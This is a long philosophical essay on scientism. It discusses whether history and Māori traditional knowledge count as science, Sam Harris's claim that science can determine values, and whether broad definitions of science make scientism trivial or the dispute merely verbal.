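His account suggests that Hempel was right that historians need generalisations but wrong about which ones. Valla needed general facts about texts, such as that languages change and that forgers make mistakes about earlier periods, but he had no law about emperors who give away provinces.

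### Traces of a vanished world

Carol Cleland, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, argues that geologists and palaeontologists reason in much the same way. *Historical Science, Experimental Science, and the Scientific Method* (2001) contrasts them with experimenters, who usually take a hypothesis, produce the conditions it describes and vary them to rule out misleading results. Geologists cannot recreate the extinction of the dinosaurs, so they proposed several causes and looked for what Cleland calls a "smoking gun", a trace that one hypothesis explains much better than its rivals do.

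The iridium in the rocks, for example, could at first be explained by either a meteorite or an exploding star. An exploding star should also have left a certain kind of plutonium, but researchers looked for it and found none.

Cleland thinks this method works because events usually leave many traces. If a ball breaks a window, the glass scatters into hundreds of pieces, and you need only some of them to tell that there was a window. Predicting that a window will break is much harder, because you would need to know about everything that might get in the ball's way. On this view, people who study the past have an advantage that makes up for their inability to experiment.

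The philosopher Derek Turner objected that nature also destroys traces. His example was the colour of dinosaurs, which he thought palaeontologists would probably never know. In 2010 two teams reported that they had worked out the colours of some feathered dinosaurs from the shapes of tiny pigment-bearing structures in the fossils. Turner is still right that some traces are lost for good, as when an archive burns, but his example shows that it is risky to say in advance which ones.

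Historians face a difficulty that geologists don't, because the people who wrote their sources may have lied or, for example, exaggerated the size of an army. Historians therefore have to ask who wrote a document, for whom and why, and they usually need to know the writer's language well. This is a real difference in technique, but geologists' methods can still be used to study human beings. In metamagician3000's *Nice para from Harris* (2010), the philosopher Russell Blackford points out that a theory about how people lived in 100,000 BC would probably count as scientific. Historians take over for periods that left texts to read.

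One of his readers, a historian, thought that history should count as an empirical field but not as a science, because its evidence is too poor. The surviving accounts of Alexander the Great's death, for example, date from centuries later and rest on works that are now lost, so there is good reason to be unsure whether he was murdered. But poor evidence is a weak reason for excluding history from science, since palaeontologists sometimes have to work from a single jawbone, and historians of the last century often have more evidence than they can read.

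Philosopher of science Philip Kitcher offers a different defence of the humanities in his essay *The Trouble with Scientism* (2012), which uses "scientism" as a criticism. He argues that historians and anthropologists have knowledge even though they have no general theories like those of physics. An anthropologist who has lived in a village for two years may know why one family refuses to attend another's weddings, even without a general theory of weddings. Kitcher also thinks people exaggerate how general the natural sciences are. Much of biology and earth science consists of accounts of particular systems, and we may learn little about one river delta by studying another.

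This counts heavily against Rosenberg, who denies that history gives knowledge, but not against Quine, who counted history as a science. Anyone who accepts what Tucker and Cleland describe can still choose whether to call Valla a scientist, though German speakers, who have the word *Wissenschaft*, would find it odd not to. Hempel and Collingwood disagreed about method, but most people who ask today whether history "is a science" already agree about what historians do and disagree mainly about the label.

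### Seven professors and a school course

The dispute over traditional knowledge is harder to resolve. In 2021 a New Zealand government working group proposed giving *mātauranga Māori* parity with other bodies of knowledge in the NCEA, the country's main school qualification. Mātauranga Māori is the knowledge of the Māori people, including their culture, values and worldview. The group also proposed a course in which pupils would discuss how people had used science to support colonisation.

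That July, seven professors at the University of Auckland, among them biologists, psychologists and a philosopher of science, objected in a letter to the *New Zealand Listener*, *In defence of science* (Clements, Cooper et al., 2021). They argued that science is universal, with origins in Egypt, Mesopotamia, Greece, India and the medieval Islamic world as well as Europe. They said indigenous knowledge is critical for preserving culture and local practices, plays key roles in management and policy, and may help science advance, "but it is not science". They thought treating it as equivalent to science would patronise and fail indigenous people.

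More than 2,000 people signed an open letter in reply. Two of the signatories later reproduced it in *A response from Shaun Hendy and Siouxsie Wiles*. The letter said that indigenous knowledge is not lesser than other kinds and that Māori methods have always overlapped with the scientific method. It called mātauranga "far more than just equivalent to" Western science. It added that scientists had championed racism and eugenics, and had long excluded indigenous people except as subjects of study.

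Institutions mostly took the second side. In *Vice-Chancellor comments* (2021), the University of Auckland's vice-chancellor described the two kinds of knowledge as complementary and said the letter had caused "considerable hurt and dismay". The New Zealand Ecological Society "completely rejects" the letter and gives both kinds of knowledge equal status. According to RNZ's *University academics' claim mātauranga Māori 'not science' sparks controversy* (2021), the country's Royal Society objected to a "narrow and outmoded definition of science". Three of the letter's seven signatories were Fellows of the Society. In *He Pānui Statement* (2022), the Society explained that some people had taken this to mean it did not support mātauranga, and that it had issued its earlier statement in response to their concerns.

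The two sides agreed more than their tone suggests. If mātauranga is "far more than" science, then as a whole it is not science, as the professors said. The professors also granted that it contains useful knowledge, and their opponents claimed only that its methods overlap with those of science. But the professors thought that mātauranga "falls far short" of science at discovering universal truths about the world, while their opponents refused to rank either below the other.

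Either ranking is hard to interpret when applied to two such large bodies of knowledge. Universality is a poor standard anyway, because a tide table for one harbour is good science. Looking at particular claims seems more useful.

### Muttonbirds, a lizard and a life force

Even severe critics of "other ways of knowing" accept that traditional peoples learned a lot by observation. Clark's *Other Ways of Knowing* (2026) mentions that the Inuit knew when ice was safe to cross and that people in ancient Mexico and Central America bred maize. Clark objects to the claim that people can also learn about the world from spirits, ancestors, dreams or clairvoyance. That distinction is sound, but many traditions contain both kinds of claim, sometimes in the same story.

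Rakiura Māori, from the far south of New Zealand, have long harvested the chicks of the sooty shearwater, or muttonbird. In 1999 the ecologists Phil Lyver, Henrik Moller and Christopher Thompson published a study based on harvest records that a muttonbirder had kept for years. They found that changes in the harvest tended to come before the swings in Pacific climate known as El Niño and La Niña. The muttonbirder's observations were careful and other people could check them, so by the standard of epistemic evaluability they were as good as a biologist's field notes.

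A story from Matatā, a small coastal town, is a mixed case. Dan Hikuroa, a Māori earth scientist, describes in a 2017 paper how local tradition treats a stream as a giant lizard that flicks its tail from side to side. People who knew the story had reason not to build near the lower part of the stream. In 2005 heavy rain sent mud and boulders down on the town, which destroyed houses but did not damage the *marae*, the Māori meeting grounds. Hikuroa concludes that such traditions contain knowledge gained by methods consistent with science and explained according to a Māori worldview.

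This is a reasonable interpretation. Geologists can test the story's claim that the stream changes course violently, and they can find old debris in the ground that supports it. One flood is modest evidence that the story kept the marae safe, since their builders may have chosen higher ground for other reasons. The claim that a lizard causes the floods is different. If the lizard is just a vivid way to remember the danger, there is nothing to refute. If someone says the lizard is real but undetectable, no flood could count for or against the claim.

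*Mauri*, often translated as "life force", caused the most trouble in the school courses. According to a Ministry of Education document, the group developing the biology and chemistry courses worked four Māori concepts, including mauri, into all four assessment standards and removed all references to "Western Science". Draft material for chemistry described mauri as present in all matter. In a seminar in The Panda's Thumb's *Chemistry Professor Paul Kilmartin on "mauri" in the NZ Chemistry/Biology curriculum* (2022), Kilmartin asked, "But what is mauri?", and said that teachers and pupils needed to know.

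Kilmartin asked the right question. If the mauri of a lake is its capacity to support life, ecologists can measure the oxygen and count the fish, and the word is a Māori name for something they already study. If mauri is a force in every particle, somebody has to explain how a particle with mauri behaves differently from one without it. If there is no difference, every possible observation is equally likely with or without mauri, and chemists have no reason to teach it as chemistry. It may still be an important idea about how people should treat lakes. The NZ Herald reported that teachers and pupils in a 2022 pilot in 92 schools commented favourably on the inclusion of mātauranga, but their approval doesn't answer Kilmartin's question.

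The Māori psychiatrist Mason Durie would probably reject this way of sorting claims. Lillis and Schwerdtfeger (2021), who sympathise with the seven professors, quote him as saying that you can't understand mātauranga with the tools of science, or science with the tools of mātauranga, and that if you try "you mess it up". Durie may be right about the meaning of a ceremony or a genealogy, but he seems to be wrong about observations, because ecologists used the muttonbird records without distorting them. His remark is also a problem for the people who wanted to put Māori concepts into chemistry.

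The disagreement over tested local knowledge is therefore largely about whether to call it science. Supporters of broad scientism have the same reasons to include the muttonbirder as Coyne has to include the plumber. With claims about undetectable forces or messages from ancestors, the disagreement is about method, because only one side accepts a source of belief that nobody can check.

### The New Zealand dispute in 2026

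Erica Stanford became New Zealand's education minister in November 2023 and rewrote the whole school curriculum. The New Zealand Government's *Updated science and social sciences curriculum prepares students for a changing world* (2026), her announcement of the final science curriculum for Years 0 to 10, describes the curriculum as "knowledge-rich" and does not mention Māori knowledge in science. According to the Ministry of Education's *Science and Social Sciences released*, schools should start using the curriculum in 2027 and have until the end of 2028 to introduce it fully. Schools that teach in the Māori language get a separate science curriculum, called Pūtaiao.

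The main argument has moved to those schools. Māori educators had written a framework for them based on mātauranga, but the ministry dropped it in 2024. In September 2026 the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates complaints that the Crown has broken its 1840 treaty with the Māori, found that sidelining the framework breached the treaty. *What happened to the uniquely Indigenous Māori curriculum?* (Moss, 2026) quotes the Tribunal's description of the replacement as a "curriculum delivered in te reo Māori [the Māori language] rather than a Māori curriculum". Moss advises a teachers' union and gave evidence against the government. A second report followed in October, according to OurActionStation's *Protect Te Tiriti o Waitangi and Honour the Findings*, a petition asking the prime minister to act on both reports.

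The Tribunal was deciding who has the authority to design Māori education, not whether mātauranga is science. Moss's complaint illustrates the difference. She objects that the new curriculum organises Māori knowledge "within western structures". Someone who holds that view might well be offended if a supporter of broad scientism called mātauranga a branch of science, even if the supporter meant it kindly.

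### Harris on science and values

In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), the American neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris argued that science can determine human values. *Facts & Values* (Harris, 2024), a podcast transcript, summarises the argument. Harris holds that values depend on conscious minds, because only conscious beings can suffer or flourish. Since minds are part of nature and subject to its laws, he reasons, there must be right and wrong answers about what makes conscious beings flourish, and science can in principle find them. He pictures all possible experiences as a landscape whose peaks are the best lives and whose valleys are the worst. There may be many peaks, just as there are many healthy diets, but people can still be badly wrong about how to reach one.

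Harris defines science very broadly. In a note to the book, which Blackford quotes, he says that the assassination of John F. Kennedy is a fact within science "broadly construed", meaning our best effort to form a rational account of empirical reality. He went further in 2014 in Edge's *Our Narrow Definition of "Science"*, saying that we should stop treating science as separate from other rational thought. In his view, anyone who keeps to the highest standards of logic and evidence is thinking scientifically, and the divisions between disciplines come mostly from university budgets and buildings. His example is the Shroud of Turin, the supposed burial cloth of Jesus. Whether it was a medieval forgery was a question for historians until chemists learned to date cloth by its radioactive carbon.

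The Shroud of Turin is a good example of the unity of factual inquiry, and Valla would have welcomed radiocarbon dating. The example is less helpful for ethics. Chemists could help the historians because both wanted to know how old the cloth was. Philosophers who ask whether we may break a promise to make people happier already know the facts about the promise, so more facts about it would not answer their question.

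### The prize essay

In August 2013 Harris offered $2,000 for the best essay of under 1,000 words against his book, and $20,000 if one changed his mind. More than 400 people entered. Blackford judged the contest and chose an essay by Ryan Born, who had taught philosophy at Georgia State University. The essay is in *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (Harris, 2014).

Born argues that Harris assumes that well-being is what is good and that we ought to maximise it, though these are the two claims he most needs to establish. No experiment supports either. Once we accept them, scientists can find out which policies increase well-being, but they are filling in the details of a moral theory they didn't discover.

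Harris had already answered in his book that every science rests on values it cannot prove. Physicists assume that evidence and consistency matter, and doctors assume that health is good. Born thinks both comparisons fail. Valuing evidence does not commit a physicist to Newton or Einstein, but someone who assumes that well-being is the only good has already decided between the main theories of ethics. We can hardly conceive of medicine without the aim of health, but we can easily conceive of an inquiry into morality that leaves open whether well-being is the highest good, and serious philosophers deny that it is.

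Harris (2014) stands by his view in his reply, *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*. He says that physicists cannot justify logic without using it, so Born is asking ethics to meet a standard that no science meets. He denies that his assumption settles the results in advance, because it leaves room for countless peaks, some stranger than he can imagine. He also argues that everyone really shares the assumption, since nobody would defend Kant's rules if keeping them reliably made everyone miserable. He adds that we cannot coherently doubt that the worst possible misery for everyone would be bad.

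Harris argues convincingly that the worst possible misery is bad, but as Blackford points out in his report on the contest, agreeing on that doesn't tell us how to rank everything else. Suppose a government could measure well-being on a scale from 0 to 10 and had to choose between two policies for a village of ten people. Under the first, everyone scores 8. Under the second, nine people score 10 and the other scores 0. The second policy produces more total well-being, 90 against 80, but many people would think it wrong to adopt it. People could accept every measurement and still disagree about which policy to choose. Harris compares puzzles about collective well-being to Zeno's paradoxes, which mathematicians eventually solved. Someone may solve these puzzles too, but probably not by taking more measurements.

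The reply about countless peaks also misses Born's point. Harris leaves open which lives are best, but he treats as settled what makes one life better than another, which the rival theories dispute. A person may think we should keep a promise to someone who has died, even if breaking it would make the living slightly happier. Harris answers such cases by looking for further consequences, such as the effect of breaking the promise on our characters, and he counts potential consequences as well as actual ones. This gives him so much freedom that it is hard to think of a moral judgement he could not accommodate, much as Adler could fit any patient to his theory.

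In 2024 he added that defining morality by well-being is as legitimate as defining physics by the behaviour of matter and energy. Physicists don't invite creationists to their conferences, and he thinks that people who study morality may likewise ignore anyone who doesn't care about human flourishing. But physicists also have evidence to show a creationist, such as rocks whose age conflicts with the creationist account. There is no comparable evidence to show someone who puts fairness above total happiness.

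### How much of the quarrel is verbal

Harris admits that his use of "science" may be confusing and calls the book's subtitle, *How Science Can Determine Human Values*, "an albatross". He says that readers who accept that there are moral truths but don't want to call the pursuit of them science are making "a semantic choice that has no bearing on my argument".

Harris and Born are closer on this point than they seem. Born says that the premise about well-being needs a philosophical defence. Harris defends it as philosophers do, with imagined cases and appeals to intuition, and his definition of science includes good philosophy. They could agree that careful reasoning can show what is valuable and differ only about whether to call that reasoning science.

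The label "science" matters more for ethics than for history, because most people who hear that science can determine values will think of laboratories and brain scans. One of Blackford's readers complained that Harris borrows the authority of science for a much wider kind of inquiry, and Blackford himself says that nobody may use a word in one sense to argue for something and then claim to have proved it in another. Born's objection succeeds if "science" is meant in the narrow sense, because observation alone does not establish that well-being is the only thing of value, and calling the additional reasoning "science" doesn't make it more reliable.

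People also disagree about ethics itself, and redefining terms will not resolve that disagreement. Harris thinks that only effects on conscious experience can matter, while many philosophers think that fairness or honesty matters in its own right. Others, including Rosenberg, deny that there are any moral truths.

Scientists can still settle many moral arguments between people who want the same thing. One of Harris's examples is corporal punishment in American schools. Many of its supporters believe that it makes children better behaved and happier in the long run, and psychologists can find out whether it does. If it does the opposite, those supporters have a reason to change their minds without needing a theory of value. Persuading a parent who thinks that a disobedient child simply deserves to suffer would take a different argument.

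## Does a broad definition of science make scientism trivial?

Sam Harris can count moral philosophy as science because he counts all careful reasoning as science, and Coyne does much the same for plumbing. Critics think that defenders who stretch the word this far save scientism only by emptying it. Pigliucci makes this *triviality charge* against people who let every academic discipline into science. According to Hietanen and colleagues, Peels and de Ridder make it against people who let in any source of belief that we can check, including the senses and memory. Their objections combine into a dilemma:

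1. A supporter of scientism must define "science" either narrowly, as the natural sciences, or so broadly that it covers every source of knowledge.
2. On the narrow definition, scientism is false, because people know things that no natural scientist found out.
3. On the broad definition, scientism is true only because of what "science" means, and it rules nothing out.
4. So scientism is either false or trivial.

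This dilemma concerns strong scientism. The second premise is hard to deny, because historians gain knowledge and so do people who look out of windows. The first is doubtful, because some definitions of science fall between the broad and the narrow. *Wissenschaft*, for example, covers the work of historians but not that of mechanics.

The third premise combines two complaints, and one can be true without the other. If a hospital defines "medicine" as any treatment that has passed a fair trial, then it is true by definition that only medicine has passed a fair trial, but the hospital will still turn homeopaths away. It rejects homeopathy because of the trial results, which nobody could have learned from the definition.

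### Subways and martinis

Pigliucci travels to work at City College in New York by bus and subway. In 2018 he wrote on the Blog of the APA that one could describe his knowledge of the route as the result of years of "observations" and "experiments" that tested "hypotheses" about the transit system. Anyone who wants to call this science may do so, he says, but will "end up sounding pretty ridiculous". In a 2020 article for the same blog, he adds that he knows how to make a variety of martinis but wouldn't have recognised this as science when he was a practising biologist.

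He has read and written papers in both biology and philosophy and thinks the two kinds have very little in common. Biologists and philosophers both use their best understanding of the facts and their best reasoning, but he says that if this is enough to make something science, hardly anything falls outside it and the definition is useless.

These examples show that the broad usage is odd English. But they also count against another of Pigliucci's claims, that if "science" covered all the academic disciplines, there would by definition be no other ways of knowing. He knows the quickest way from his home to City College, and no academic discipline is devoted to that, so strong scientism would be false under this definition rather than trivial.

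Pigliucci also points out that equating science with reason is an old idea. He quotes David Hume, who tells us to ask whether a book of theology or scholastic metaphysics contains any reasoning about quantity or number, or any reasoning from experience about matters of fact. If it contains neither, Hume says, "Commit it then to the flames". Pigliucci thinks this test has serious problems, and he may be right. But the test does rule something out, since many books in eighteenth-century libraries would have failed it.

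### Strong scientism by logic alone

Hietanen and colleagues accept a very broad definition of science. They observe that researchers have to suit their methods to their subjects. Analysing how people talk would reveal little about dark matter, and a particle accelerator, they say, would reveal little about historical events, although historians have used one to study Gutenberg's ink. In their view, the sciences share *epistemic opportunism*, the policy of using whatever practices demonstrably give reliable knowledge and abandoning those that don't. A physicist looks for ways she might be wrong when she calculates a margin of error, and a gender studies scholar does the same when she asks whether her own biases or her choice of interviewees have distorted her results.

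From this policy they derive strong scientism "by logical inference alone". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Science uses the methods that people can show to give reliable knowledge, and no others.
2. So any method that people can show to give reliable knowledge belongs to science.
3. So science is the only source of demonstrably reliable knowledge.

They add that strong and weak scientism then become more or less the same, because methods outside science give no knowledge of this kind for science to improve on.

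Hietanen and colleagues argue that scientists should be opportunists, because if science ought to seek demonstrably reliable knowledge, scientists ought to use whatever achieves it. If an opponent objects that scientists are not opportunists in fact, Hietanen and colleagues answer that science *as it should be* would still be the only source of such knowledge.

Strevens would probably dispute both answers, since he thinks scientists do well to ignore beauty even where it is a good guide. Hietanen and colleagues could reply that ignoring beauty is also a practice that has worked. But if ignoring useful evidence can count as using whatever works, it is hard to imagine a successful science that would not count as opportunistic.

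### A definition, not a discovery

The argument has a gap unless its first premise is a definition. Suppose an orchestra hires every good violinist it hears and dismisses every bad one. There may still be good violinists outside the orchestra whom it hasn't heard yet. Similarly, scientists may be willing to adopt every reliable method, but other people may already be using one that scientists haven't heard of.

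The muttonbirder in New Zealand, for example, kept his harvest records for years before ecologists published a study of them. If he learned from his records in those years without doing science, strong scientism is false. To avoid this conclusion, Hietanen and colleagues must say that he was already doing science because his method worked. Only their definition of "science" supports that answer.

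If scientism is true by definition, nobody could discover that by studying the record of science. Hietanen and colleagues also defend scientism differently, as a hypothesis that people could test by comparing methods. In a contest to predict the weather, meteorologists might lose to farmers who use old sayings. But once "science" means whatever demonstrably works, scientific methods can't lose, because the farmers' sayings would count as science if they won. The eradication of smallpox is then no evidence for scientism, since the thesis would be just as true if nobody had ever cured a disease.

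Opponents of scientism can also win the argument by definition if they treat the term as pejorative. Haack admits that such a definition makes the wrongness of scientism "a trivial verbal truth", and goes on to ask when deference to science *is* inappropriate, which no definition can settle. Similarly, someone who defines science as whatever works still has to find out which methods work.

### Revelation and bare intuition

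Hietanen and colleagues insist that their version of scientism is informative because it excludes some sources of belief. It rules out sources that have turned out to be worthless and sources that nobody can check, such as divine revelation and pure intuition. They say that if someone claims to know something purely by intuition, and nobody can independently check whether she is right, we can't determine whether her intuition is reliable.

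This doesn't exclude everything that people call revelation. If a prophet announces every evening whether it will rain the next day, anyone can check his forecasts. A prophet who was right 95 times out of 100 would pass the opportunist's test, wherever he thought his forecasts came from. But if he also describes the afterlife, nobody can check what he says. His success with rain doesn't give us the kind of reason to believe him that we have for trusting a thermometer in a place where we can't measure the temperature any other way. We understand why a thermometer should work in a new place, but we have no idea why an ability to forecast rain should extend to knowledge of the afterlife.

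If science is defined as whatever demonstrably works, it follows by definition that science is the only source of *demonstrably* reliable knowledge. The claim that science is the only source of knowledge is substantive, because it also requires that all knowledge be demonstrably reliable. Many religious believers would deny that, and so would a reliabilist, since a process can be reliable even if nobody ever checks it.

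This extra premise is epistemic evaluability applied to all knowledge, and one can state it without mentioning science. Headaches are an awkward case for it, because a woman who has one knows it, but other people can check this only indirectly, for example by watching how she behaves. If indirect checks aren't enough, strong scientism is again false rather than trivial.

Three of the six authors later asked whether a view based on evaluability is really scientism, since all good argument requires evaluability. Turunen and colleagues answer that science inspired the view, because they were trying to explain why science succeeds. This explains how they arrived at the principle, but a judge could have arrived at it by watching trials.

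### Boudry's tea leaves

Boudry likes the 2020 paper but thinks that opportunism eventually makes scientism trivial. Suppose we discovered that people could reliably predict the future by reading tea leaves. Scientists would try to explain this, and meteorologists might start using tea leaves. Boudry thinks it would be "lame" to say that scientism was still correct because reading tea leaves was now part of science. The discovery would be a radical departure from science as we know it, and we would have to overhaul our scientific picture of the world.

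Boudry's solution is to require *methodological continuity*. He holds that all valid ways of knowing are continuous with the methods of the sciences, namely observation and various kinds of logical and statistical inference. The plumber's search for a leak meets this condition, but tea-leaf reading would not, so scientism would be refuted if tea-leaf reading worked. Boudry is confident that this won't happen and that any method completely detached from those of science is rubbish.

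With this change, scientism is no longer true by definition. It also has more opponents than we would expect if it were trivial. In the 2017 chapter that he quotes, Boudry gives theology, analytic metaphysics (which tries to work out by argument what kinds of things exist) and phenomenology (the study of experience from the point of view of the person having it) as examples of pursuits too detached from science. Many philosophers work on the last two and think they are learning something.

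The tea leaves might not break continuity, however. Suppose someone who reads them forecasts the next day's weather correctly on 340 days of the year, while the weather service manages 310. Physicists might then find that the leaves clump together when the air is damp, which would make a teacup an unusual instrument for measuring humidity. Or the leaves might predict football results as well, and nobody might ever find out how. Even then, as with a dowsing rod that passed its tests, people's only evidence that the leaves worked would be a count of their successes, and counting successes is an ordinary scientific method.

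Boudry's condition could therefore apply either to a source of knowledge or to the way people check it. If he means that people can check every good source by observation and inference, even tea leaves that worked wouldn't refute him, because anyone who convinced us that they worked would have used observation and inference to do it. His thesis would then be nearly as hard to refute as the opportunist's. If he means that the source itself must resemble the ones scientists use now, tea leaves that worked could refute him, but he has to say how close the resemblance must be.

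### How large a departure?

Pigliucci agrees with Boudry about the tea leaves. But he asks how we should decide when a departure is radical enough that something is no longer science, and whether that is a scientific question.

Changes in method are a better measure of the departure than changes in theory. Quantum mechanics forced physicists to overhaul their picture of the world, and nobody thinks it refuted scientism. But a long series of small changes in method can add up to a large one. A modern clinical trial, with its randomisation and statistics, would have puzzled Galileo, although researchers developed it in modest steps.

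If Boudry means continuity with today's methods, a good method invented in 2300 might refute him by not being continuous with them. If each generation's methods need only be continuous with those of the generation before, almost any method, even reading tea leaves, could eventually qualify if the change were gradual enough.

These difficulties make the thesis vague, but a vague claim can still be false. There is no exact height at which a person becomes tall, yet it is false that everybody is tall. A new kind of microscope is clearly continuous with present science, and a private message from an angel clearly isn't. Boudry's thesis is least helpful in unclear cases, such as a phenomenologist's careful description of grief, which are the cases philosophers mostly disagree about.

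Pigliucci would define science by ordinary usage. This doesn't count against Boudry's view, because Boudry called plumbing continuous with science but never called it a science. Pigliucci objects that finding one's way around the subway would then also be continuous with science, but Boudry can accept that. In his 2018 post Pigliucci himself says that there is "a continuity, of course" between science and other fields, including philosophy and history.

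### Five definitions compared

Strong scientism is a different claim under each definition, so different things would refute it.

| "Science" means | What this leaves outside science | What would refute "only science gives knowledge" |
|---|---|---|
| Natural science | History, the other humanities and everyday observation | A historian who knows who signed a treaty |
| *Wissenschaft*, the academic disciplines | Trades, crafts and everyday observation | A mechanic who knows why a car won't start |
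| Whatever evaluably works | Sources that have failed and sources nobody can check | Knowledge from a source nobody can check, but never the discovery of a new method that works |
| Whatever is continuous with current methods | Revelation, bare intuition and tea leaves | A reliable source quite unlike any that scientists use now |
| Any use of facts and reason | Guesswork, wishful thinking and blind obedience | Knowledge that somebody reached without facts or reasoning |

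Many historians know things outside natural science, and many mechanics know things outside *Wissenschaft*, so strong scientism is false under both definitions. Only defining science as "any use of facts and reason" makes it fully trivial. If "reason" means good thinking of any kind, a counterexample would have to be something a person knows without any good basis, and most people wouldn't call that knowledge.

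Weak scientism, the view that science is the best source of knowledge, is not trivial if "science" means the natural sciences or the academic disciplines, because some other source could turn out to be better. If "science" means whatever works in a way we can evaluate, or any use of facts and reason, there is hardly any other source to compare it with, and the view becomes nearly trivial.

Mizrahi's scientism isn't trivial, because he doesn't count all observation as scientific. He contrasts Galileo's observations of Saturn through a telescope with lying around and gazing at the night sky. He explains that an empiricist can say both give knowledge, but according to scientism as a thesis about knowledge, only scientific observation does. That thesis is informative, but its strong form is probably false. In February 1987, for example, Oscar Duhalde, who operated a telescope at an observatory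 in Chile, stepped outside and noticed with his naked eye a new point of light, which was the brightest supernova anyone had seen for almost four centuries.

Pigliucci ends his 2020 article with a minimal version of scientism that he thinks everyone except creationists could accept: the natural sciences are "the major sources" of knowledge about the natural world. This is also close to trivial, since natural sciences are by definition the sciences that study the natural world. He would presumably say it is worth stating because creationists deny it. But a supporter of broad scientism can defend her view in the same way, since people who believe in revelation deny it.

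### Doing without the word "science"

Because "science" has so many meanings, people may think they disagree about science when they disagree only about the word. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about the meaning of some expression. In his main example, taken from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if this means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once people see that the answer depends on what "go round" means, they have nothing left to argue about.

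Coyne complains on Why Evolution Is True that Pigliucci is "deeply preoccupied" with separating science from nonscience. Chalmers's test for whether a dispute is verbal is to ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides can still state a disagreement. Without the word "science", Coyne can still say that a plumber finds a leak by looking, forming a hypothesis and testing it, and Pigliucci has no reason to deny it. Their disputes about plumbing and the subway are therefore verbal.

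Other disputes survive the ban:

- Can anyone know why Louis XIV died unpopular? Rosenberg and most historians disagree.
- Can a person learn something about the world from a revelation that nobody can check? Boudry and many religious believers disagree.
- Can people find out by argument alone what kinds of things exist? Boudry and many metaphysicians disagree.
- Do physicists' theories explain and predict things better than literary scholars' interpretations do? Mizrahi says yes, and Wills might ask why an interpretation should predict anything.

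These are the questions worth arguing about, and we can discuss all of them without deciding who deserves to be called a scientist. Williamson's question whether mathematics counts as science leaves us with less to argue about once we set aside the label, since nearly everyone agrees that people learn theorems by proving them. How proof can give knowledge is still puzzling, but that puzzle doesn't depend on whether we call mathematics a science.

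Chalmers points out that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between some people and real between others. If somebody believed that good plumbers find leaks by a sixth sense, Coyne's claim that plumbing is science would lead to a real dispute about how plumbers work.

Banning one word is not always enough, because another may also be causing confusion. Pigliucci asks whether he would be justified in yelling at a noisy neighbour, and says that the answer depends less on the measured noise than on his own values and the rules of the building. He offers this as a kind of justification unrelated to science. But yelling is an action, and epistemological scientism concerns what justifies *beliefs*. If we also ban "justified", his question becomes whether he ought to yell, and a supporter of scientism who says nothing about ethics need not have an answer.

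Chalmers also recognises that disputes about words sometimes matter. Whether a killing counts as "murder" can decide a trial, and whether people call an act "torture" can change how they feel about it. The word "science" can have similar effects, since a claim that counts as science may get into the chemistry syllabus. This is a good practical reason to care who gets the label, but the label doesn't make anybody's beliefs better supported.

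### Borrowed prestige

Critics suspect that some defenders of scientism take advantage of the word's power. The defenders argue for the broad sense of "science", which is easy to defend, and then enjoy the prestige of the narrow one. Imagine a university president who reasons like this:

1. Science is our only source of knowledge.
2. Historians are not scientists.
3. So historians give us no knowledge, and we should spend their salaries on chemistry.

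The first premise is plausible only if "science" includes all careful inquiry, while the second is true only if the word has its ordinary English sense. The president needs both premises, but no single meaning of "science" makes both plausible.

Pigliucci accuses people who call all reasoning about facts "science" of "naked cultural colonization", because they define everything else out of existence or into irrelevance. Haack's first sign of scientism is the use of "science" as a term of praise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that scientism often draws its appeal from grouping some especially successful results and contrasting them with trends its supporters dislike.

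People can make the same mistake with evidence. Supporters of scientism often cite vaccines and Mars rovers, which are achievements of science in the narrow sense. If science includes every careful attempt to establish a fact, its record also includes mechanics replacing the wrong part and detectives arresting the wrong person. Science in this broad sense has surely done much worse on average than physics, so the success of physics doesn't show how reliable broad science is.

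Hietanen and colleagues reply that broad scientism doesn't force the methods of the natural sciences on anyone. Each field can keep its own practices if people can check that they work. When someone wants to replace one field's methods with another's, they say, we have to examine which methods do better in that case. They also deny diluting scientism to escape criticism, because the broad version already had supporters such as Quine and Dawkins. Nor is it dishonest to give a broad definition at the start, as Boudry does by putting "Broadly Construed" in his title, and then keep to it.

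This clears them of the president's mistake. It is less clear why they want the word "science", since they say that the label on a practice has no bearing on its reliability. Their reason is that the methods people call "science" have been the most successful, and they suggest that evaluability and opportunism explain this success. Here "science" means the actual sciences, which might have had a worse record, whereas in the argument from logic alone it means whatever demonstrably works, which could not have failed to be successful. Hietanen and colleagues come close to shifting between these senses themselves when they put the explanation and the argument side by side. The explanation is more interesting because it could be wrong. If Strevens is right, for example, scientists owe their success to a much stricter rule.

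### Dropping the word "scientism"

The physicist Sean Carroll proposed dropping the word "scientism" in 2013, in Preposterous Universe's *Let’s Stop Using the Word “Scientism”*, after an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker had started a quarrel about science and the humanities. Carroll had earlier thought the word might be useful, but he came to think that people used it to mean treating science as the right approach where it isn't. In his view, because people disagree about where science is the right approach, they end up arguing about a definition.

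Carroll lists nine views that the word "scientism" can cover. They include the view that all rational thinking is essentially science, the view that scientific progress is entirely good, and the view that nothing supernatural exists. A person could easily hold one and reject the others. Carroll points out that Rosenberg calls his own view scientism and denies that science can discover objective moral truths, while other people get the same label for saying it can. He advises critics to say exactly which mistake they think someone has made.

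Carroll's advice is good for anyone who wants to use "scientism" as an accusation. One of his readers replied that the word does describe something real, a tendency to treat science as all-powerful and to be impressed by scientific-sounding jargon. But a critic can describe that tendency directly, as this reader did, without using the word. Carroll's case is weaker against philosophers who use "scientism" for a thesis they have carefully stated. "Empiricism" also covers several views, and philosophers avoid confusion by saying which one they mean.

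Carroll thinks people should be asking, "For what kinds of problems is a scientific approach the best one?" That is a better question than what "scientism" means, but the answer still depends on what counts as "scientific". Coyne and Pigliucci could agree completely on how to find a leak in a sink and still give opposite answers about whether a scientific approach is the best one for finding it.
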